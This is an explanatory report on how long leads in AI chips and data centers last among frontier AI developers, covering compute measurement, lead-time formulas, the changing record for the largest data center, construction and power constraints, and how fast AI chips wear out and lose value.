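# How Long Leads in Chips and Data Centers Last in Frontier AI Competition

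## What an infrastructure lead is and how to measure how long it lasts

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-funded are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai follow them. All of them depend on compute, the computing capacity a developer can use, which requires chips, data centers and electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses filings, satellite images and press reports to estimate what the companies do not disclose. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was on track for an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

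Companies spend part of that money on serving existing customers and part on getting ahead. A developer or country with more usable compute than a rival has an infrastructure lead. How much the lead is worth depends on what the compute is used for.

### What compute is for

Developers use compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over enormous amounts of data. Experiments, mostly at smaller scale, show which training methods are worth using. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

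*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind the models it released. The estimated share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. So a developer with twice the compute can mostly do twice as much trial and error, but a rival that learns which trials succeeded may not need to repeat them.

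Inference competes with research for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after research took the larger share the year before. Two developers with equal compute can therefore have quite different amounts available for research if one serves many more customers.

### Chips, buildings and power

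The central piece of equipment is the accelerator, a chip specialized for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Its supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor and is the most expensive part of the package.

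A single accelerator cannot train a frontier model, so builders connect thousands of them. The interconnect is the set of links between chips, racks and sites that lets them work on one task. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. A data center also needs a building, chillers, substations, and either a grid connection or a gas plant on the site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as the city of Seattle and takes around two years to build. SpaceXAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days.

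Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including everything from servers to water. The estimate depends heavily on how long the servers and network last. It rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

Developers use different chips, so comparing their computing power requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed leaves out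 memory and interconnect, which matter a lot for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series (November 2026) reported that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is therefore a fair unit for comparing fleets of the same date but a rougher one for comparing across years.

### Owning compute and using it

Most of the companies that own the bulk of the world's accelerators do not train the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the largest cloud and internet companies) and the cloud company Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or some five million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost no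 compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and its competitor Google.

Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, yet their frontier laboratories could use only a part of it. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies run large recommendation systems for advertising, feeds and video. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of what each laboratory actually used look like this:

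| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Google's lead over OpenAI in chips owned was too large for anyone to close in a year. OpenAI may still have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in chips used, though the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. A parent company can change that division faster than anyone can build a data center.

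Rented compute can also change hands quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI. If nothing else changed from the end-2025 medians, that contract alone would raise Anthropic's lead over SpaceXAI from about 1.9:1 to about 4.7:1, without adding any chips to the world's supply.

Much of the compute that developers announce does not exist yet. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had committed roughly $321.4 billion to leases that had not yet begun, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites the same filing for that figure, which is an upper limit, and adds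 that Anthropic also intends to have data centers of its own. Signed leases add nothing to a developer's lead today, but they are a reasonable guide to who will lead in 2028.

The gap between countries is wider. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its median estimate would make up about a third of China's total compute.

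### A lead as a ratio and as a time

The simplest way to state a lead is as a ratio. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-center capacity by its own disclosure, and Anthropic had about 1.4 GW by an estimate in an internal OpenAI memo, a lead of 1.36 to 1. But when every competitor multiplies its capacity each year, a ratio alone gives little idea of how far apart two of them are. To show that, the ratio has to be converted into a length of time.

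Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute doubles every T months. One doubling time ago the leader had half of what it has now, two doubling times ago a quarter. It therefore stood at the follower's present level log₂(R) doublings ago:

calendar lag = T × log₂(R)

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the computing capacity the follower has now. The capacity of the world's largest single AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a twofold lead corresponds to a lag of about 7 months and a tenfold lead to about 23. If the follower grows as fast as the leader has, it will take the same number of months to reach the leader's present level.

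The length of a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each added month takes more compute than the last. Going from parity to twice a rival's compute gives a seven-month lead. Going from twice to four times adds another seven months but takes twice as much additional compute.

The formula can be tried on a real gap between countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that in November 2026 Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. That is a ratio of about 14, which the formula converts to a lag of about 27 months. The record of past sites agrees fairly well with this result. Seven percent of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 is about 77,000, and the largest site in the world had about 80,000 in August 2024, 27 months earlier.

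The length of a lead in months, however, depends on whether it is measured in compute or electric power. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for compute. Newer chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, which almost exactly accounts for the difference. The same ratio between two developers is therefore a longer lead in months when it is measured in power than when it is measured in compute. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling every six months.

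| Lead over the follower | Doubling every 6 months (OpenAI's compute) | Every 7 months (largest site, compute) | Every 10 months (largest site, power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 23 months | 33 months |

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, while catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two differ when the follower does not grow at the leader's old speed. Suppose a leader has 2 GW and has doubled every six months, while a follower has 1 GW and doubles every twelve. The calendar lag is six months, since the leader had 1 GW half a year ago. The catch-up time is twelve months, and if the leader keeps its pace it will by then have 8 GW. A report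 that the follower is "six months behind" would be true but quite misleading. The same distinction applies to AI models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that one Chinese model was about five months behind on the backward measure and that Chinese developers were more than eight months behind on the forward one.

Reaching the leader's present level is still not drawing level with the leader, which has moved on in the meantime. For that the follower has to grow faster. If the leader's compute grows at a continuous rate g₁ and the follower's at g₂, the two are equal when the difference in growth has eaten up the initial ratio:

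time to parity = ln(R) / (g₂ − g₁)

If g₂ is no larger than g₁, the follower never reaches parity. If the rates are equal, the ratio and the lag in months stay constant, while the gap in gigawatts keeps growing.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. As continuous rates these are ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 3 = 1.099, a difference of 0.288 a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity and Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.305. If capacity grows at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would match OpenAI after 0.305 / 0.288 = 1.06 years, or about 13 months. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's calendar lag at the end of 2025 was a little over three months, and its catch-up time to 1.9 GW was under three.

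This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because spending does not translate directly into capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet by OpenAI's own estimate Anthropic ended the year with about 70% of OpenAI's power, possibly because its spending rose late in the year. Prices also differ between contracts, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium for Colossus 1. Still, the results of 5.7 GW for OpenAI and 5.6 GW for Anthropic are in line with some outside forecasts from spring 2026, which put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

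The time to parity is also very sensitive to its inputs, more so than the lag, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. If Anthropic grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the time to parity would rise from 13 months to 24. Starting from the median estimates in H100-equivalents instead of gigawatts gives 16 months. A single date for one developer overtaking another therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

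Both formulas also assume that growth stays steady and that a unit of compute is worth as much next year as it is now. A lead can end because the equipment loses value, because rivals build more, or because a given capability comes to need less compute. How long a lead lasts depends on which of these happens first, and on whether the leader can use its head start to build another lead before then.

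## How long the largest data center stays the largest

A company most visibly loses an infrastructure lead when a rival builds something bigger. This is easy to track for single sites, because a campus that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of the largest known AI data centers, going back to August 2024. In June 2026, the list was as follows.

| Largest site | Took the record | H100-equivalents | Days at the top |
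|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion, Nebraska (Google) | August 11, 2024 | 80,000 | 22 (list begins here) |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | September 2, 2024 | 100,000, then 200,000 from February 2025 | 294 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 23, 2025 | 300,000 | 113 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | October 14, 2025 | 370,000 | 70 |
| New Carlisle | December 23, 2025 | 470,000 | 66 |
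| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | February 27, 2026 | 490,000 | 24 |
| New Carlisle | March 23, 2026 | 690,000 | 66 |
| Prometheus | May 28, 2026 | 760,000 | still first in June 2026 |

After Colossus 1, a data center typically stayed the largest for about two months. But Epoch's later estimates change part of the list. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October 2026, the Ohio site had only 419,000 H100-equivalents from January until the end of August, because halls that looked finished from above were still waiting for electricity. New Carlisle had more than that the whole time, so Prometheus was never the largest. New Carlisle was the largest for 173 straight days, from December 2025 to mid-June 2026.

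Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the second half of that site to June 14, which brought it to 769,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the third phase of SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site to June 15, which brought it to 1.11 million. These dates would make Fairwater Atlanta the world's largest AI data center for one day, but both are estimates that could be off by months, so the one-day lead is not meaningful. Colossus 2 has been the largest site by compute ever since, for more than five months as of the end of November.

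Removing Prometheus hardly changes the trend. Epoch fitted a line through ten record points and found growth of 3.3 times a year, which is the seven-month doubling time. The record rose almost fifteenfold in the nearly 27 months between Colossus 1 in September 2024 and Colossus 2 in late November 2026, which is still a doubling every seven months. The estimate is uncertain, though. Epoch reran the fit 1,000 times, each time randomly shifting the capacities and dates within their margins of error, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which correspond to doubling times of about ten and five months.

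Ranking data centers by electric power, which doubles more slowly (every ten months), also changes which ones count as the largest. In Epoch AI's list by power, Google's 237 MW Papillion site stayed ahead of Colossus 1 until February 2025, although it had less compute. Colossus 1 therefore led for 294 days by compute but only 126 days by power.

### Measuring a data center from above

Companies seldom publish the size of a site, so Epoch estimates it from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch identifies the chillers, cooling towers and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone. It then divides the IT power by the power each of the company's usual chips needs to estimate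 the number of chips. It also checks its estimates against permits for generators and gas turbines. Where a company discloses its chips, Epoch calculates the IT power from their number and the power each server draws, which is more reliable. SpaceX's stock-market filing, for instance, listed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first phase of Colossus 2.

Opening dates are harder to determine. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is visibly missing. Better evidence is sometimes available. On August 31, 2026, a drone filmed Prometheus in infrared. The roof vents on four of the six southern tents were bright, and those on the other two were dark. The neighboring gas plant seemed to be running at about 69% of its capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.

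Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model alone can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed, although it was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch knew the actual cooling capacity. Epoch expects its dates for record holders to be right to within three months about 80% of the time. Leads of 24 or 66 days are shorter than that margin, so it is often uncertain which data center was the largest in a particular month. It is much clearer that the record changed hands several times in two years.

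Two of Epoch AI's pages disagree about which data center is largest. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI's overview of all its tracked sites put Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW, with New Carlisle still at 1,037 MW. Both rankings could have been right when published. New Carlisle passed 946 MW only when two more buildings opened, around October 19, and the figure for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW afterwards. That rise may reflect new equipment or just better evidence about existing equipment, as Epoch had not expected the next building to open before February 2027. The later ranking is the better one to use, but the gap in each is 10 to 20%, well inside the margin of error.

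Colossus 2 was clearly the largest data center by compute in late November, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene had 1.019 million, and New Carlisle had 818,000. New Carlisle runs Amazon's Trainium2, an older chip, and gets about a third less computation out of each megawatt than Colossus 2.

### Why the record changes hands so often

Builders open large sites in pieces. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon put seven buildings into service in June 2025, four more that December, five in March 2026 and two in October, and should add fourteen in March 2028. The Abilene campus has eight buildings of about 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists them as starting up one or two at a time between September 2025 and November 2026, which multiplied the site's compute by eight in 13 months. The sites competing to be the largest data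 center are therefore usually unfinished, and a site can lose the lead and regain it when its next few buildings open.

Many companies also build large sites at the same time. In late November 2026 the five largest sites by compute belonged to five different owners, SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. None of the sites that overtook Colossus 1 was a response to it, because work on them began first. Work started at Fairwater Atlanta in April 2023, at New Carlisle in February 2024 and at Colossus 1 in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. How long a new record lasts depends mostly on what rivals started building a year or two earlier, which can be seen in satellite images.

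How long a data center stays the largest also depends on its margin. Fairwater Atlanta opened with about 1.23 times the compute of New Carlisle. With the record doubling every seven months, a lead of that size should last 7 × log₂(1.23), or about two months, and Fairwater Atlanta's lasted 70 days.

Colossus 2 looks likely to stay the largest far longer than any other site since 2024. When Epoch published its list in June 2026, it expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. The first site it expected to pass Colossus 2 was Google's Goodnight, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. That would give Colossus 2 more than 15 months as the largest data center.

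Since then, most projections for the challengers have become later or smaller. In June, Epoch projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would open in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects that it will open at the end of 2028 with 2.8 million. In October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million. The developer QTS is building that site, probably for Meta. Epoch had also expected it to open with 990,000 in mid-November 2026, which would have made it the world's third-largest site, but it was not in the top five later that month. Colossus 2 should grow to about 1.8 million early in 2027, and Goodnight's 2 million would then be only a tenth larger.

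The first site on course to become the largest by a wide margin is Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will have 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million at the New Mexico site at the end of that year. No Chinese site is on course to become the largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's campus to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

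So Colossus 2 could remain the largest site, or nearly so, for almost two years. But this forecast covers only sites already under construction. SpaceXAI took Colossus 2 from land clearing to largest data center in 15 and a half months. A company that broke ground in December 2026 and matched that pace would be done in spring 2028, about when Microsoft is due to finish.

### How long a large site takes to build

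SpaceXAI reported building Colossus 1 in 122 days, but it started with an empty Electrolux factory, and nobody has built a larger data center as quickly. By the typical lead times Epoch AI gave in 2025, a developer could rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost at once, while buying tens of thousands took about half a year. A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips took one to two years, and a site of a gigawatt or more, or the power plant to supply it, took two to three. New chip factories took even longer. These figures suggested that each tenfold increase in scale added about a year.

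From this, Epoch forecast that the growth of compute would soon slow. Investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion in steps, waiting to see whether each step earned money before deciding on the next. If each step took longer than the last, the wait between decisions would lengthen too. Epoch's example was OpenAI's compute, then worth about $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch acknowledged that the slope was weakly established, and that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months to the lead time.

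Construction in 2026 allows a partial test. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, November 2025) listed five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power during 2026, with the expected month for each. Total power includes cooling and other overhead, which Epoch assumes by default adds 20% to IT power for hyperscalers and 40% for others. The last column applies those defaults to Epoch's later estimates.

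| Site | Work began | First phase open | Months to first phase | 1 GW of total power, forecast | 1 GW of total power, later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached, about 0.8 GW |
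| Prometheus | converted in 2025 | October 2025 | – | May 2026 | not before 2027 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Three of the five data centers reached a gigawatt, two to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta has no further buildings on Epoch's schedule. Prometheus is a special case because it began as a conventional data center in 2017 and changed purpose in early 2025 (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026). Abilene took 29 months from first work to a gigawatt and New Carlisle took 25, both within Epoch's range of two to three years. Colossus 2 took less than 16 months.

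SpaceXAI's two sites are the best comparison for the claim about scale because they share a builder and a city. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents a little over four months after work began, and Colossus 2 reached eleven times that capacity after 15 and a half months. The roughly tenfold increase took 11 more months, which is very close to Epoch's estimate. However, this is only one pair of sites, and one of them began with a ready-made building. Hyperion also fits the claim, with four years between land clearing and its expected opening at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

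The expected slowdown has not arrived. By its own figures, OpenAI went from about 0.6 GW of data-center capacity in 2024 to about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly a threefold rise against the 2.2 times in Epoch's example, and the record for the largest site was still on its seven-month trend in late 2026. Investors funded each expansion before the previous one had paid off, and a company that cannot finish a single site faster can build several at once. SpaceX is the extreme case. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company had 3.6 GW under construction in November 2026 and had raised its plan for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW, roughly as much data-center capacity as Google has built since 1999. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the plan is feasible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. But most of that capacity was still only planned, and Epoch's list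 of late openings is a reason to doubt that it will open on time. Longer lead times seem to slow a single site, but so far they seem to have slowed whole companies much less.

### Power, permits and neighbors

At several of the largest sites, the power supply now takes longer to complete than the buildings. Three of Hyperion's nine main buildings were complete in September 2026, and their cooling was nearly complete. Yet Epoch expects no computing there before the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW. At Prometheus, Meta had put up all twelve of its northern tents by August 2026. Six were due to start in November with a new gas plant next door. Epoch expects the other six to stand idle until mid-2028, when their own plant should be ready.

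The grid can be just as slow. Before a utility connects a load of several hundred megawatts, it has to check whether its lines and power plants can handle the demand, and often has to build new ones. It also has to deal with requests for power from what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", projects without firm plans to build. Developers therefore increasingly bring their own supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers, nearly nine times the roughly 20 GW that the 99 sites Epoch tracks could draw together in late 2026. Much of that capacity will presumably never run, but plans on this scale show how little developers trust the grid to deliver on time.

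SpaceXAI also owes much of its speed to generating its own power with gas turbines. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 1 had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. The company removed the temporary ones once the substations were running. For Colossus 2, it placed turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch suggests may have been to get faster approval.

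Local opposition is a newer barrier. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, 71% of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area. In Ohio, Wilmington's planning commission set aside an Amazon proposal because of unanswered questions, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, where OpenAI already has a site. In New York, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, a tribe and the Sierra Club are suing over a 500 MW project, and the state has not decided whether the governor's July executive order on hyperscale data centers applies to it. Opposition has stopped few of the very large sites so far. AIAIAI.FYI's map shows 96 operating or under construction and only eight contested, blocked or cancelled, although the list of eight was compiled by hand and is surely incomplete.

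These barriers favor companies with sites that are already connected. A newcomer has to find land, power and a county willing to host it, while Amazon can add fourteen buildings in New Carlisle beside the eighteen it already runs there. But an incumbent meets the same obstacles whenever it needs a new site, as Amazon did in Wilmington. Because the barriers slow everyone's next project, they tend to preserve the existing ranking.

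### The largest site and the largest fleet

The size of a company's largest data center is a poor guide to how much compute it has in total. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet on Epoch's list it had the largest site for three weeks in 2024 and has not regained the lead. Google spreads its chips across many sites. Epoch's June data include 17 of them, none with more than about 310,000 H100-equivalents at the time. SpaceXAI had the world's largest site in 2026, but at the end of 2025 it had the least compute in use of the five leading American developers. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that xAI also added less capacity over twelve months, about 1 GW, than Microsoft (2 GW) or Amazon's cloud business (3.8 GW). Epoch AI estimates that its site data covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

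The owner of the largest site may also share it. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Anthropic does not own a record-holding site, but in November 2026 it had access to New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Lake Mariner. Together, these sites had almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2.

The largest data center is not necessarily the largest cluster working as a single system, because Epoch counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, published in September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou still called Colossus 1 the largest such cluster, nearly three months after New Carlisle had passed it on Epoch's list. They made an exception for Google, which trains models across several data centers at once and so does not need a giant site.

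## How fast AI chips lose their value

A lead in compute can also shrink because the chips behind it age, even if no rival opens a larger site. People who argue about how fast this happens often mix up three periods. A chip's physical life lasts until it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run, where the cost includes what the same electricity could earn with newer chips. Its book life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, a newsletter for investors, Zeoli (2026) puts the physical life at seven to nine years and the usual book life at six. The sceptics Zeoli answers assume about three years.

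### How long the hardware works

The most quoted figure on chip failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected ones, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 interruptions work out to about nine a year for every hundred chips, which many people repeat as a 9% annual failure rate.

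That figure counts stopped jobs, though, and most stopped jobs do not end with a broken chip. All the chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one stops the rest until engineers restart the run from its last saved copy. The faulty chip is often back at work soon afterwards. For example, when an H100 detects a bad row in its memory, it marks the row and switches to a spare at the next reset.

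Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed this process on Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Built-in recovery mechanisms dealt with 92% of the H100s' uncorrectable memory errors, but errors still caused downtime. One server was out of service for about 19 hours after a single memory fault, and servers were unavailable for an average of nine or ten minutes a day.

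Faults are also concentrated in a few bad chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same cluster, found 38,905 memory errors of one serious type. Four of the 848 chips produced all of them, and one produced 99%. Most appeared while operators were still testing the machine.

Zeoli calculates replacement rates from the Delta data, in which operators physically replaced six chips. The rates are 0.36% a year for the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, and 0.82% a year for the H100. They rest on very few replacements, about four A100s in 1,100 chip-years and two H100s in 243. Two replacements are compatible with a true H100 rate between roughly 0.1% and 3% a year. Delta's A100s and H100s were also busy only 51% and 41% of the time, less than a commercial cluster would want. But heavier use does not seem to raise failure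 rates much. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older V100 chips at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had an uncorrectable memory error.

Large training runs have become more reliable too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. Faulty GPU computation fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning chips. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

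Newer systems may fail more often in their first months. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of unsigned research notes, cites a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that about 15% of deployed Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, go back to the manufacturer. The notes describe these returns as early failures that testing can screen out. If the second-hand figure is roughly right, early faults can delay a new lead, but they are weak evidence of how long the surviving chips will last.

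Cloud companies keep AI chips in service for well over three years. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 at nine years, Microsoft Azure retired the V100 in 2025 at eight, and both clouds retired the K80 at about seven. None of these chips was retired because it had stopped working. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilized. The claim that heavy use makes a chip fail in one to three years comes from a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect.

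### What each generation adds

A working chip loses value because better ones arrive. IntuitionLabs notes that Nvidia has released a new design about every two years, with Hopper (the H100) in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and announced Rubin in January 2026. The speed and power figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets. The rent for the A100 is Zeoli's range. The other rents are medians of prices posted by 69 providers. The research firm AIMultiple compiled them, and Akash Network, which sells computing capacity, published them.

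| Chip | Announced | Speed in H100-equivalents | Power of the chip | Power with its share of the server | Rent per hour, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 W | 0.81 kW | $1.02–1.58 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.0 | 700 W | 1.28 kW | $3.38 |
| H200 | 2023 | 1.0 | 700 W | 1.28 kW | $4.47 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2.3 | 1,000 W | 1.79 kW | $6.22 |

For each kilowatt of server power, the H100 does about twice as much arithmetic as the A100, and the B200 does about 1.6 times as much as the H100. Together, these gains average about 36% a year, close to Epoch AI's 40%. Other comparisons show much larger gains. *GPU Useful Life* puts the gain at three to four times per generation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in spring 2026 that Blackwell chips produced 30 times as many tokens (word fragments) per second on frontier models as Hopper chips had a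 year earlier.

These figures measure different things. Peak arithmetic leaves out memory, interconnect, and the lower-precision number formats that newer chips handle well. The 30-fold gain also includes a year of software improvements, some of which would have sped up the older chips too.

Rents suggest that customers pay for more than computing speed. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, 141 GB instead of 80 GB, and it rented for about a third more. Per H100-equivalent, an A100 rented for $3.20 to $5.00 an hour, while a B200 rented for about $2.70. A fleet of old chips is therefore worth more than you would expect from its total H100-equivalents, at least to customers whose work fits on those chips.

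### When a new chip should replace an old one

When a site uses all of its fixed power supply, the owner can keep an old chip running or give its power to new chips. The old chip's purchase price doesn't matter to this choice because that money is already spent. Its resale value matters little, since owners rarely move a rack once it is installed. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), the credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other cloud companies also exclude GPU servers from the usual permissions to sell equipment.

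The old chip is then worth what it earns in a year minus what it costs to run. A new chip earns more but has to repay its purchase price, spread over the years it will serve. Since power is what limits the site, the owner should compare earnings per kilowatt, and keep the old chip as long as

(old rent − old running cost) / old power > (new rent − new running cost − new purchase cost per year) / new power

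If a site has power to spare, an old chip is worth running whenever its rent exceeds its running cost. The same chip can therefore have a longer economic life there than at a site where power is scarce.

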